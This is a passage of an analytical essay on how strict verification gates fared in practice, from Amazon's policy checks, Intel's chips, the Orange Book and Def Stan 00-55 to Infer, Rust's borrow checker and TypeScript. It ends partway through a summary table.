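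Use of the tool grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* also gives a figure of more than a billion across Amazon's uses of such solvers. That number overstates how many items pass through a gate, because several solvers race to answer each question, the tool repeats its analysis whenever a policy changes and at regular intervals, and many answers go into a report without blocking anything.

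Some of these tools do block. When a customer changes the policy on a storage area that has public access turned off, the tool checks the new policy while the customer waits. If the solvers can't determine in time whether the policy allows public access, the system treats the data as public and locks outsiders out. Handling timeouts this strictly can harm customers. Amazon's developers give the example of a smart lock, where a timed-out query could leave a customer locked out of their home.

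The developers faced this problem when they tried to replace an old solver with its successor. On a test set of about 15,000 queries, the new version answered some that the old one could not, but failed to finish within 30 seconds on others that the old one had completed in that time. Letting unfinished queries through would have solved the customers' problem but loosened the gate. Instead, the developers improved the new solver and ran it alongside the old one, which took more machine time and maintenance but kept the rule intact.

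This is good evidence that an organisation can respond to friction with better tools instead of weaker rules, even at very high volume. But Amazon was in a favourable position because it owned the checker, could buy as many computers as it needed, and was selling security to the people whose work it checked. Its customers can also switch the block off, so it protects only those who leave it on.

At this volume, people can attend to almost none of the calls. If one call in a million needed a minute of someone's time, a billion calls a day would take 1,000 minutes, more than the 720 minutes available at the desk in the model. A gate on this scale therefore depends on a specification that nearly everyone can share.

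### Chips after the Pentium

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's new Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. It calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. The processor used a lookup table to divide, and five of its entries were missing. Very few pairs of numbers triggered the fault, and testing had missed them.

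Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the extra accuracy. After a public outcry, it agreed to replace any affected chip and took a charge of $475 million. The outcry shifted most of the cost of the bug from customers to Intel, which could have prevented it.

Division suits formal proof well because its specification is short and undisputed, and it has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Intel expanded its use of formal verification after 1994, and it replaced much of the usual testing with proof for the arithmetic and execution units of later processors. It did so partly because of the cost of the Pentium's division bug and partly because tools for checking circuits were improving.

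Elsewhere in the industry, the more common technique was property checking. An engineer writes a short statement about part of a circuit, for example that two components never send data over the same wires at once. A tool then tries to prove that the statement holds in every state the circuit can reach, so the engineer doesn't have to write a proof. If the tool finds a violation, it shows the engineer a sequence of steps that leads to it.

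Property checking is hard to apply to a whole chip because each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, so a circuit with only 100 bits may have about 10³⁰ of them. Some algorithms avoid visiting the states one by one, but engineers still apply property checking mostly to parts of a chip and test the whole by simulation. They have a strong reason to check carefully, because a fault in a finished chip may require the company to change the design and manufacture the chip again, which the industry calls a respin, while faulty software can be corrected with an update.

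Chip design is also the closest thing to a long-running test of whether better tools can keep up with growing demands. Siemens, which sells chip-design and verification software, has surveyed the industry with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. The survey measures first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chip is good enough to go into production.

Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, published on a training site that Siemens runs, reports that the success rate stayed between 30% and 33% for years despite large investments in verification technology and hiring. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), published on the same site, interprets this history more favorably. Designs kept growing while success stayed fairly stable, so verification must have been improving about as fast as designs became more complex.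 Both readings are reasonable, since companies needed better tools and more people just to keep up with that complexity.

More recently they appear to have fallen behind. The *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* (Siemens, 2024) put first-silicon success at 14%, the lowest in two decades, even as more companies adopted formal verification. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) put it at 5%.

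The fall from about 30% to 14% is hard to interpret because Siemens changed how it found participants in 2024. Until 2022 it recruited from industry lists, including members of its own training site. Afterwards it used an outside company that screened people for relevant experience. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises caution when comparing results from before and after the change. This change does not affect the fall from 14.4% to 5%, because both surveys recruited in the same way.

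In Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 320 of the 604 participants worked on the relevant kind of chip, so the latest figure of 5% represents about 16 people if all of them answered the question. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated designs, so part of the decline could reflect who took part.

Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, does not think any single cause, such as a shortage of engineers or poor methods, explains the decline. He points to chips that now combine many processors with their own software and must meet more safety and security requirements. The finished chip can fail because of how its parts interact, even when every part is correct and every formal property holds. If Foster is right, more of the risk now lies in behaviour for which nobody has written a property.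 Formal checks would then cover a smaller share of what can go wrong, even if the tools work as well as ever and no one has weakened the checks.

The survey cannot show whether companies loosened their checks under pressure. Chip makers don't usually have a strict gate for the whole design. Instead, managers weigh simulations, proofs and other evidence when deciding whether to start manufacturing. They are under pressure, since verification takes about half of project time and most projects are behind schedule. AI has probably not had time to change much. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly.

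Siemens has a commercial interest in these results because it sells formal verification products and benefits when customers believe that verification is getting harder. It promotes the survey on a blog for those products (Siemens, 2026). The decline also reflects somewhat poorly on Siemens, however, because many of the projects whose first chips did not work presumably used its tools or a competitor's.

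### Was proof too hard, or did the losses fall on other people?

Practitioners tended to say that difficulty held formal methods back. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* asked 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, what was limiting adoption. The three main categories of answer were education, tools and the industrial environment, which covered contracts, schedules and changes of staff. As remedies, they most often suggested training, tools that fit better into existing work, and better evidence of the benefits.

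The researchers chose people who already had some interest in or experience with formal methods. Such people know what makes the tools awkward, but the sample would have left out a manager who never considered proof because bugs cost the company little. Larger surveys can have the same limitation if they question only experts, who are poorly placed to explain why other people never looked at the method. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), for example, put 30 questions to 130 experts, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

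The aerospace answers are still informative because an aircraft manufacturer suffers badly when its software causes a crash and already has to satisfy a certification authority. If formal methods had stayed rare only because developers escaped the consequences of bugs, aerospace companies should have adopted them readily. But the people surveyed there named training and tools as major barriers, so difficulty must have been a separate obstacle.

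The seL4 figures allow a rough estimate of how the two explanations combine. Heiser's figure of $6 million for around 25 person-years works out to roughly $250,000 per person-year. Klein's forecast implies that building a second kernel with a proof would take about 4 more person-years than building one conventionally, which would add about $1 million. If the bugs prevented by the proof had an expected cost of $5 million to everyone affected, a company would gain by paying for the proof only if it bore more than a fifth of that loss.

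If proof becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold drops from a fifth to a fiftieth. Many companies that had good reason to avoid proof would then choose it, even though they still bear only a small part of the damage. This is the best argument for expecting easier proofs to spread. It assumes bugs remain as costly as before, but more capable AI may also reduce the expected loss per item, as the £10 gate in the model showed.

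The successes differ in who would have paid for a fault and in how much a single piece of formal work could cover.

| Case | What the formal work covered | Who would bear the loss from a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | Safety software in use for decades | Passengers, and the operator that chose the method |
| Airbus | Flight software for every aircraft of a type | Passengers, and the manufacturer |
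| Pentium and its successors | Every copy of a chip | Users at first, then Intel |
| Amazon access policies | One question for all customers | Mainly the customer, partly Amazon |

In the first three cases, the organisation that decided to use proof also expected to bear heavy losses from a serious fault. Intel's case is the strongest evidence, because Intel had learned from the outcry how large its share of the loss could become. The claim that losses fell on others therefore explains fairly well where formal methods began.

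That explanation fits Amazon's policy checks less well. Customers had always risked exposing their own data by mistake, but few could use the tool while they had to write specifications for it. Use grew rapidly after Amazon removed that work and built the checks into its services. Some of the growth came from Amazon's decision to run the checks automatically, so it doesn't measure how many customers would have asked for them, but the main change still seems to be that the checks became easier to use.

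I expect cheaper proof to matter most where people already care about the result but can't afford the work, and less where a company can ship a faulty product and leave its customers to deal with the consequences.

These cases provide less evidence about what happens when the amount of work to verify rises quickly. RATP's specialists worked on software that changed slowly, and the seL4 team could spend a year updating its proofs for one difficult change. Amazon did handle an enormous volume, but only by checking the same property for every policy. A new feature that an AI agent adds to a program usually needs a new specification, which no supplier can write in advance for all its customers.

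## What happened to rules that made formal proof compulsory?

RATP, Airbus and Intel used formal proof because they expected to bear the losses from a serious fault. The defence ministries of the United States and Britain tried to make their suppliers use it. In principle, such a requirement addresses the problem of losses that fall on someone other than the supplier, because the ministry that would suffer from a fault also decides what to buy. But both ministries had dropped their requirements by 2005, long before AI could write proofs.

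### Secrets on a shared computer

The American rule grew out of time-sharing, which in the 1960s let many people use one computer at once. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Its cargo and passenger flights were largely unclassified, but a few missions were secret, and the same aircraft and crews flew both. The command wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one computer, even though some of the computer's users had no security clearance.

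No existing computer could do this safely. A 1972 study for the Air Force, led by the consultant James Anderson, reported that testers succeeded whenever they tried to get round a system's security controls. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that Anderson's panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme to end it.

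The panel proposed a security kernel, a small piece of software that checks every attempt to read or change data. If the kernel is correct, the rest of the system can contain mistakes without exposing secrets, and a small kernel is easier to analyse completely. The kernel enforces rules taken from the handling of paper documents. Someone cleared to Secret may read Secret files but not Top Secret ones, and a program holding Top Secret data may not copy it into a Secret file. The Bell–LaPadula model expressed these rules mathematically so that engineers could try to prove that a design obeyed them.

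Real systems did not fully fit the model. Some programs have to break its rules, such as one that an officer uses to declassify a document, and engineers had to examine these separately. Programs can also leak information through side effects called covert channels. For example, a Top Secret program could send ones and zeros to a Secret program by filling a shared disk or leaving space on it. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe eliminating such channels as infeasible in practice, so someone always had to judge how much leakage to accept.

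Early cost estimates were optimistic. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) said a properly designed monitor, the core of the operating system, would probably cost at most 10% more than a barely adequate one. Four decades later, the seL4 team expected proof to double the effort of building a kernel.

The Pentagon at first planned to commission secure systems from contractors. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate products that companies built for the general market. It set up an evaluation centre at the NSA in 1981, and the criteria effectively took their final form in 1983. These were the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

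### What class A1 demanded

The Orange Book sorted products into classes, from C1 through C2, B1, B2 and B3 up to A1. A product in class A1 had the same security features as one in B3. The difference lay in the evidence, because the developer of an A1 product had to:

1. write a formal model of the security policy and prove that it was consistent;
2. write a formal specification of what the security-critical part of the system does;
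3. show that this specification satisfies the model, by formal proof where the tools allowed it;
4. show by informal argument that the code matches the specification;
5. use formal analysis to look for covert channels, and justify any that remained.

The proof therefore covered the design but not the code. Developers also had to use specification and proof tools that the evaluation centre had endorsed. The government classed some automated theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment under its export controls, which probably discouraged companies from building commercial products around them.

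A1's requirements applied only to companies that wanted the A1 label. Any vendor could aim for a lower class, and agencies could buy those products. Only a handful of products reached A1, including SCOMP, a secure minicomputer from Honeywell, and network products from Boeing and Gemini Computers. For SCOMP's successor, the XTS-200, Honeywell sought the lower B3 class.

Evaluation could take years, and evaluators spent much of that time reading documents and questioning developers. The rating applied to a particular version of the product, so a vendor that changed the product had to produce new evidence or sell the new version without the rating.

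### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s trying to build an A1 system for its VAX computers. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012) records that Lipner helped lead that effort, so he had tried to meet the Orange Book's hardest requirements before he wrote its history.

Digital's engineers built a virtual machine monitor, which makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual computer could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems at its own level of secrecy, so customers could keep their existing applications. The design also meant that the engineers didn't have to analyse a complete operating system. The monitor performed well enough for them to do much of their own development work on its virtual machines. Digital cancelled the project in 1990, after it had sent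 the monitor out for trials.

Part of the trouble was that assurance work caused delays. Any significant change to the kernel could affect the formal specification, the argument linking that specification to the code, and the search for covert channels, while engineers working on an ordinary operating system could change the code, test it and ship it. In the years Digital spent on its kernel, customers moved from large shared machines towards networks of smaller ones, so the original problem of many users on one computer became less pressing.

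The kernel also lacked features that customers expected. Its first version reportedly did not support Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office. Adding Ethernet support would have enlarged the part of the system that needed analysis. The delay was also partly responsible, because a team that needs so long for each change has to leave features out.

Demand was also weak, and Digital did not expect enough sales to justify continuing. The missing features explained some of this, but even military customers had been willing to accept weaker security. In the 1970s the Air Force's data centre at the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to work on a system that held Top Secret data. It bought Multics, a commercial system from Honeywell, with security labels added but no security kernel. This seemed acceptable because the gap between the users' clearances and the data's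 classification was small.

A project to rebuild Multics around a kernel ended in 1976, early in the design phase. Lipner writes that some senior Air Force executives thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully backed the project's funding.

### A rule for the wrong kind of computer

The Orange Book also tied its requirements to a type of product that was in decline. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that the classes were aimed at standalone computers. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, calls the preset packages of features and assurance well thought out but says they fitted other products badly. A firewall or a database needs different security features from an operating system. The evaluation centre published an interpretation for networks, which helped, but vendors and evaluators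 then had to agree on how each requirement applied.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, eventually replaced the Orange Book. It lets a vendor state what security a product offers and choose how much assurance to seek. Its highest level still requires formal verification of the design, but few vendors attempt it. After almost 15 years, the scheme moved to simpler requirements and a more predictable evaluation process.

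Lipner concludes that the Orange Book led government and vendors to invest heavily, and that both the regime and its security model were then "largely abandoned". He offers this as a warning to people who want to mandate better security. MacKenzie and Pottinger had similarly written in 1997 that the way the secure computing market worked had undercut the high-assurance systems.

### Britain's Defence Standard 00-55

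The British rule concerned safety rather than secrecy. The Ministry of Defence wanted formal methods used for software whose failure could kill someone, such as weapon or aircraft controls. In April 1989, an MP asked whether the new standard would make formal methods mandatory. The minister answered that consultation would settle how far it would do so, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament.

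The draft came out later that year and caused an argument that lasted well beyond the consultation. Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, describes the standard as a forum where the country's safety-critical software engineers aired their fears and aspirations, mostly about the central role it gave to formal methods. Critics doubted that the tools were ready or that enough engineers had the training, much as the American aerospace engineers did in the survey of barriers to adoption. The standard's testing requirements also looked ahead of their time. Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared them with what was then possible and presented the difference as a challenge to tool developers.

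Supporters could point to some early successes. *Formal methods use and relevance for the development of safety* cites reports from Rolls-Royce and Associates and from the Darlington nuclear reactor in Canada that formal methods had been effective, but concedes that it is hard to tell which factors make a project succeed.

The ministry kept the requirement in the interim standard of April 1991. Bradley (1993) argued in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* that this was especially significant for users of Z, a mathematical notation for specifications, because the standard required formal methods across a large and influential industry.

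The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced the 1991 interim version in August 1997. Its title referred to "safety related" software, a wider category than the "safety-critical" software in the 1991 title. The requirements now varied with the risk, across four safety integrity levels. According to Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, formal specification was mandatory at the two highest levels. At the highest, suppliers also had to carry out semantic analysis, which works out mathematically what the code does. At lower levels, they could leave out some techniques if they justified it.

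The ministry declared the standard obsolete on 29 April 2005. The new edition of a companion standard, 00-56, set goals and left suppliers to decide how to meet them. According to *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, the 2007 edition requires a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. A supplier can include a formal proof in that evidence, but can also rely on tests or a record of safe use.

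One reason for the change was that defence systems increasingly contained off-the-shelf software. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, says the goal-based approach gives more flexibility, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components. A supplier that buys an operating system usually can't redevelop it from a formal specification, and may not have its source code. Under the old rule, the supplier would have had to find another component or seek an exception.

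By the definition used here, the change loosened the gate, because suppliers could now deliver software that the old standard would have blocked. The equipment did not necessarily become less safe, since a good safety argument may cover hazards that a formal specification of the software leaves out, such as an operator misreading a display.

Because 00-56 gave little detail on software, many suppliers looked to civilian standards, while others kept using 00-55 even though it no longer applied. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) notes that 00-55 was still one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and that repeated attempts to produce replacement guidance had fallen short. The ministry decided to bring 00-55 back in revised form because of this continuing interest and its own need for clarity and consistency when buying software. Neither reason depends on compulsory proof, and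 we can't tell from the downloads how many suppliers still followed the sections on formal methods.

### Permission instead of compulsion

One of the civilian standards British defence suppliers turned to was DO-178C, which aircraft manufacturers follow to get their software certified. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets a manufacturer use formal analysis as evidence for objectives it would otherwise meet through reviews or tests. The manufacturer must justify the method and its assumptions, and must still run some tests on the real hardware. It can also choose to do everything by testing.

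Airbus replaced some tests with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed. The supplement gave other manufacturers a recognised way to do the same without having to negotiate the principle with the certification authority. Its use appears to have stayed limited, mostly to companies that already had experience with formal methods. Most manufacturers have test equipment, trained staff and years of practice in getting test results accepted, so switching takes money and effort even if the proof itself is cheap.

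Still, the cost of proof matters under DO-333 in a way that it did not under the Orange Book. A company aiming for A1 had to do the formal work on top of everything B3 required, and its customers got no extra features for it. Under DO-333, proof replaces testing that the manufacturer would otherwise have to pay for, so as proof gets cheaper, more manufacturers have a reason to use it without being forced to. But the supplement does nothing about a manufacturer that stays with testing when proof would have found more faults.

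### Would easier proof have saved the rules?

Easier proof would have helped A1 products in two ways. Engineers who could re-prove a design overnight could have added network support without waiting months for the analysis. Lower assurance costs would also have made a small market more viable. For example, if the extra assurance costs a vendor $20 million and each sale contributes $50,000, the vendor needs 400 sales to recover its money. If the assurance costs $2 million, it needs only 40, which might be enough to sustain a specialised military product.

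But proof was only part of the assurance work. Suppose a product takes eight years from first design to A1 rating, and the formal work accounts for two of them. If proof took no time, the product would still take six years, and a rival releasing a new version every two years would have released three by then. To match that pace, the government would also have had to speed up its evaluations, and the vendor would have had to produce its documentation faster.

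Class B3, one step below A1, gives a rough indication of how much the proof itself mattered. It required a formal model of the security policy, but no formal specification of the design and no proof that the design satisfied the model. If those had been the main obstacle to A1, many vendors should have settled for B3. Very few did, and most evaluated products were in the lower classes. The comparison is imperfect because B3 had demanding requirements of its own, but it suggests that the market for high assurance was small with or without the proof.

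In Britain, easier proof would have answered the complaints about tools and training but helped much less with off-the-shelf components. Although their makers could have supplied proofs, most sold mainly to civilian customers who weren't asking for any.

By then, even people who favoured formal methods were looking for lighter ways to use them. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler (2002), of the US standards institute and NASA, thought formal methods might be the only way to show that a system has no undesirable behaviour. But because of the expense, they concentrated on uses such as generating tests automatically or analysing requirements without verifying the whole system.

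Easier proof would probably have kept both rules in force longer and led to a few more A1 products, but delays and market pressure would still have weakened them. Two defence standards are not much evidence, and in both cases people did the work at human speed. An AI that updates the code, proof and documentation together could remove more of the delay than a better theorem prover would have in 1990.

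It would not have changed what buyers wanted. Both ministries could refuse to buy a product, which is a stronger sanction than any that backs AI developers' voluntary safety commitments. The American military had been the most important customer for computers since the 1940s. Even so, vendors treated its requirements as one consideration among several, and its agencies bought less secure systems when those were available sooner and did the job.

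## Which strict checks did programmers come to accept in daily work?

Government evaluators could spend years on a single product, but most programmers work with checks that run whenever they change a few lines, so even a small annoyance recurs many times a day. The most familiar of these checks are static analysers, programs that look for faults in code without running it. Most only give warnings, so they are weaker than a strict gate, but companies have used them long enough to learn when developers act on automatic reports.

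### Why developers ignored their tools

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers: 16 professionals at a large company and four graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to configure and 15 that they fitted badly into their work. One developer said, "if it disrupts your flow, you’re not gonna use it". Everyone interviewed had tried an analyser, so the study doesn't show why other developers never try one.

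Christakis and Bird (2016) surveyed Microsoft developers for *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, inviting 2,000 at random and receiving 375 replies. The biggest complaint was that the wrong checks were on by default, followed by bad warning messages, false alarms and slowness. About three-quarters of respondents would not wait more than a few minutes for results. 90% would accept a tool if 5% of its warnings were false, but 47% would accept one with 15% false warnings and 24% would accept one with 20%.

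Such limits are harder to meet with a strict gate than with an analyser. An analyser's designers can suppress any warning they are unsure about, although the tool will then miss some bugs. A strict gate can't accept doubtful items, so its designers have to get better at finding proofs instead.

Team policy, as well as usability, influenced whether people used the tools. Only 9% of the Microsoft developers had used an analyser and then stopped, and 24% of those stopped because their team no longer required it. That is about eight people, too few for a precise estimate, but Christakis and Bird also heard in other discussions that team policy often determined whether developers used an analyser. Easier tools might not have kept those eight people using one after their teams stopped requiring it.

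Christakis and Bird also examined 256 urgent failures in Microsoft's online services. Reliability errors caused 65% of them, yet the developers in the survey ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted analysers to find. At meetings about the failures, the researchers heard remarks such as "if developers don’t feel pain, they often don’t care". This fits the earlier inequality, in which someone who bears a small share of the loss has little reason to accept a check.

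But 79% of the developers said they would write at least one kind of specification, such as a precondition, if it improved the results. Most of them preferred specifications that were part of the programming language. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, but developers have since been able to use built-in checks in two languages, Rust and TypeScript.

### The same warnings at a different moment

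Facebook's experience with its analyser Infer shows how much timing can matter. Infer looks for faults such as crashes and memory errors in mobile apps and server software. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the Infer team at first ran it every night on the Android app's entire code, then assigned 20 to 30 of the problems it found to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

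The team then ran the same analysis whenever a developer submitted a change for review, and Infer posted its findings as comments beside the code. The share of reported problems that developers fixed rose to more than 70%. Facebook had put the share at around 80% in an earlier post.

Facebook's developers gave two main explanations. First, a developer who gets a report about old code has to stop their current task and recall how that code works, but during review they are already thinking about the code. Second, a report on a new change goes to the person who made it. With the nightly list, the Infer team had to guess who should fix each problem, and the person who caused it might have left the company.

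Infer was fast enough to make the new arrangement possible. It took 15 to 20 minutes on a typical change because it didn't have to reanalyse the whole app, which could take more than an hour. By default it reported only problems that the change had introduced, so developers could submit new work without first dealing with years of old warnings.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the first group of reports was small. The problems may also have differed. The nightly list covered code that was already running, and Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that many warnings about working systems never lead to a failure, so developers may have had good reason to leave some of those warnings unfixed. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% with the same analysis is hard to explain without the change in timing.

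The Infer team reduced d, the human time per rejection in the queueing model, without changing the analysis. The saving may be smaller for AI-written code, since an AI in a repair loop doesn't have to drop another task to read an error. It still matters for rejections that reach a person.

Developers could ignore Infer's comments and submit the change anyway, however, so it was not a strict gate. Facebook's work on data races shows what a stricter version would have involved. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one changes it. In 2016 the Infer team began developing a tool to prove that code had no races. The team planned to release it about a year after engineers on the Android app first asked about it, but those engineers were about to make the app do several things at once and needed help sooner.

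The team gave up on proving that code had no data races and quickly built a simpler tool, RacerD, that looked for likely ones. They instead proved that a theoretical version of the tool would, under certain assumptions, report only real races. Requiring proof of race freedom would have blocked every race, but also some correct code. RacerD was meant to avoid such false alarms, though it could miss races.

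RacerD was still useful. In the year to March 2018, developers fixed more than 2,500 of the issues it reported, about half the total, and one of the Android engineers said the conversion would not have been tenable without Infer. Facebook observed no Android races that RacerD had missed that year, apart from misses caused by three mistakes in the tool's own code. But a deadline had changed the goal from proving code free of races to finding races before the strict version was finished.

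Facebook came closer to a gate with Zoncolan, which looks for security faults in more than 100 million lines of server code. It posts its most reliable findings on the code change and sends less certain ones to an on-call security engineer, who can block the change. To keep that engineer's workload manageable, it leaves the rest on a list for specialists to search later. Zoncolan checked new changes for only about a third of its fault categories, yet over six months those checks prevented 211 severe problems, compared with 122 that specialists found in code already accepted.

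### How Rust came to reject fewer safe programs

The compiler for the programming language Rust includes a check that developers can't ignore, called the borrow checker. Each piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but Rust allows either any number of readers or a single writer at a time. The borrow checker rejects a program unless it can verify that the program follows these rules. This prevents errors such as reading freed memory, a common cause of security holes in C and C++.

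Some of the programs it refuses are safe. Here is a short example:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![70, 85, 90];
let first = &scores[0];
println!("{}", first);
scores.push(60);
```

The second line borrows the first score for reading, the third prints it and the fourth adds a score to the list. To add a score, the program may have to move the whole list to a larger area of memory, which would leave `first` pointing at the old location. Printing `first` after that could read memory that no longer belongs to the list. This program avoids the error because it prints `first` before adding the score.

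Rust nevertheless rejected this program until late 2018, because a borrow lasted until the end of the surrounding block of code. Programmers had to rearrange correct code or put extra braces around part of it. Under the new rules, called non-lexical lifetimes, a borrow ends after its last use, and Rust accepts the program.

Rust's new checker accepted programs that the old one had blocked, but it still had to show that each program met the same specification. The change improved the proof search without loosening the gate. The new checker also found faults that the old one had missed. Rust's developers let programs with those faults pass with a warning for about a year, then turned the warnings into errors.

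The checker still rejects some safe code. For example, a programmer can't normally hold writable references to two different elements of a list at once, because the checker treats borrowing one element as borrowing the whole list. A standard library function solves this in many cases by splitting the list into two separate parts.

Rust's developers also made rejections easier to deal with by redesigning the compiler's error messages in 2016 around the programmer's own code. If the example printed `first` after the list had changed, today's message would mark the line where the borrow begins, the line that tries to change the list and the line that uses the borrow again. A programmer can often see from this which line to move. In the model, better messages lower d, while the 2018 rules lower r, the share of items rejected. Both effects are hard to measure because most rejections happen on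 a programmer's own computer before anyone else sees the code.

Rust also has a built-in way to bypass some of its checks. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a programmer can do a few things that the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware directly. The library function that splits a list relies on such a block. Unlike a manager's informal exception, the marker stays in the code, where a reviewer can search for it. It works much like `sorry` in Lean, except that Rust accepts the program and people have to check the marked part.

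### Did the stricter check save time?

Google provides the most detailed evidence on whether Rust is worth the extra effort. In 2020 its programmers wrote almost all new low-level Android code in C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that by 2024 they were adding about as much Rust as C++, and slightly more Rust in the first three quarters of 2025. Google mainly used Rust for new code and left most of the old C++ in place, so it did not have to make millions of existing lines pass Rust's checks first.

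Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, The Hacker News (2025) reports. In 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Rust can't explain the whole decline, which began when Google's programmers were still writing very little Rust. Android also contains a lot of Java and Kotlin, which prevent most memory-safety errors, and Google has added other protections.

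The effect on speed is more surprising. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Changes later withdrawn (medium and large changes) | About a quarter as many |

The difference in review time came mostly from large changes, since small ones took about as long in either language. Vander Stoep suspects the team's growing experience explains why Rust's advantage increased between 2023 and 2024, so a company just starting with Rust might not see the same benefit.

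These measures begin when a programmer submits a change, so they leave out the time spent satisfying the compiler beforehand, which is when a strict check should slow programmers most. Suppose a C++ change takes ten hours to write and four to review. A 25% shorter review saves one hour, so Rust takes less total time for these two stages only if the change takes less than eleven hours to write in Rust. Withdrawing a faulty change can take far longer than an hour and hold up other teams, so the lower withdrawal rate may matter more than the shorter review.

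Google didn't assign the languages at random either. Programmers may choose Rust for new, self-contained parts of Android and keep C++ for old code that is harder to change. The overlap between the two groups of developers makes the comparison fairer but doesn't account for these possible differences in the code.

Vander Stoep claims that Android's Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on one fault in about 5 million lines, which Google fixed before release. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines. Even if the Rust code contained ten such faults, its rate would still be 500 times lower. The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because researchers have had much longer to search the older code, but the advantage is almost certainly large.

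About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks. Vander Stoep points out that most of Rust's checks still apply there and that these blocks get extra scrutiny in review.

If the time savings hold once writing time is included, they change the inequality for skipping a gate. When a check saves more time later than it takes at the start, a manager has no reason to skip it, even one who bears none of the loss. This is the best evidence so far that a strict check can survive without anyone forcing people to use it. The saving has to reach whoever decides whether to use the check, though, because a programmer facing a deadline tonight may not care that a colleague will have an easier review next week.

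### TypeScript's deliberate gaps

Microsoft's TypeScript has a much weaker check than Rust and became far more popular. It adds types to JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. A type describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or text, so a tool can report an attempt to divide a name by two.

A type system is sound if a program that passes its checks can never break the promises its types make. The published design goals of TypeScript list a sound system among the things the project does not aim for. They seek instead to "strike a balance between correctness and productivity". The array from the beginning of this reference shows the result:

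```ts
const a: number[] = [70, 85, 90, 60, 75];
const n: number = a[10];
console.log(n.toFixed(1));
```

Lean would reject the read from position 10 before the program ran. TypeScript accepts it, even in strict mode, and treats `n` as a number. When the program runs, `n` has no value and the last line crashes. A separate setting requires programmers to handle missing elements, but each team has to turn it on.

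TypeScript also lets programmers choose how much checking they want. They can give a value the type `any`, which turns off most checks on it. By default, the compiler produces a working JavaScript file even when it reports type errors, although many teams set up their systems to block such code.

These gaps made TypeScript easy to adopt. A company with a million lines of JavaScript could convert one file at a time, and code that worked but had confusing types could stay as it was. A sound checker would have rejected much of that code until someone rewrote it.

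In August 2025 TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). It had 2.63 million contributors, 66% more than a year earlier (Linuxiac, *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025*, 2025). The weak check was only one reason for its rise. Nearly every major framework for building web pages now starts new projects in TypeScript, and GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, also says types make AI-written code more reliable.

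TypeScript's early history supports the view that people accept a check when it doesn't get in their way, and its later history shows that checks can also become stricter. In March 2026, Microsoft turned strict mode on by default with TypeScript 6.0, explaining that most new projects wanted it and that demand for stricter typing kept growing. In July it announced a version that runs ten times faster, according to Releasebot's *TypeScript Updates & Release Notes*. Microsoft could tighten the check without losing the millions of people who had first become used to a lenient one.

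A team whose code fails under the new, stricter default can restore the old one by changing a single line, and even strict mode is still not sound.

### Which gains weakened the check

| Change | What people gained | What happened to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Infer's reports moved to code review | Reports arrived while the code was fresh in mind | Same analysis, still optional |
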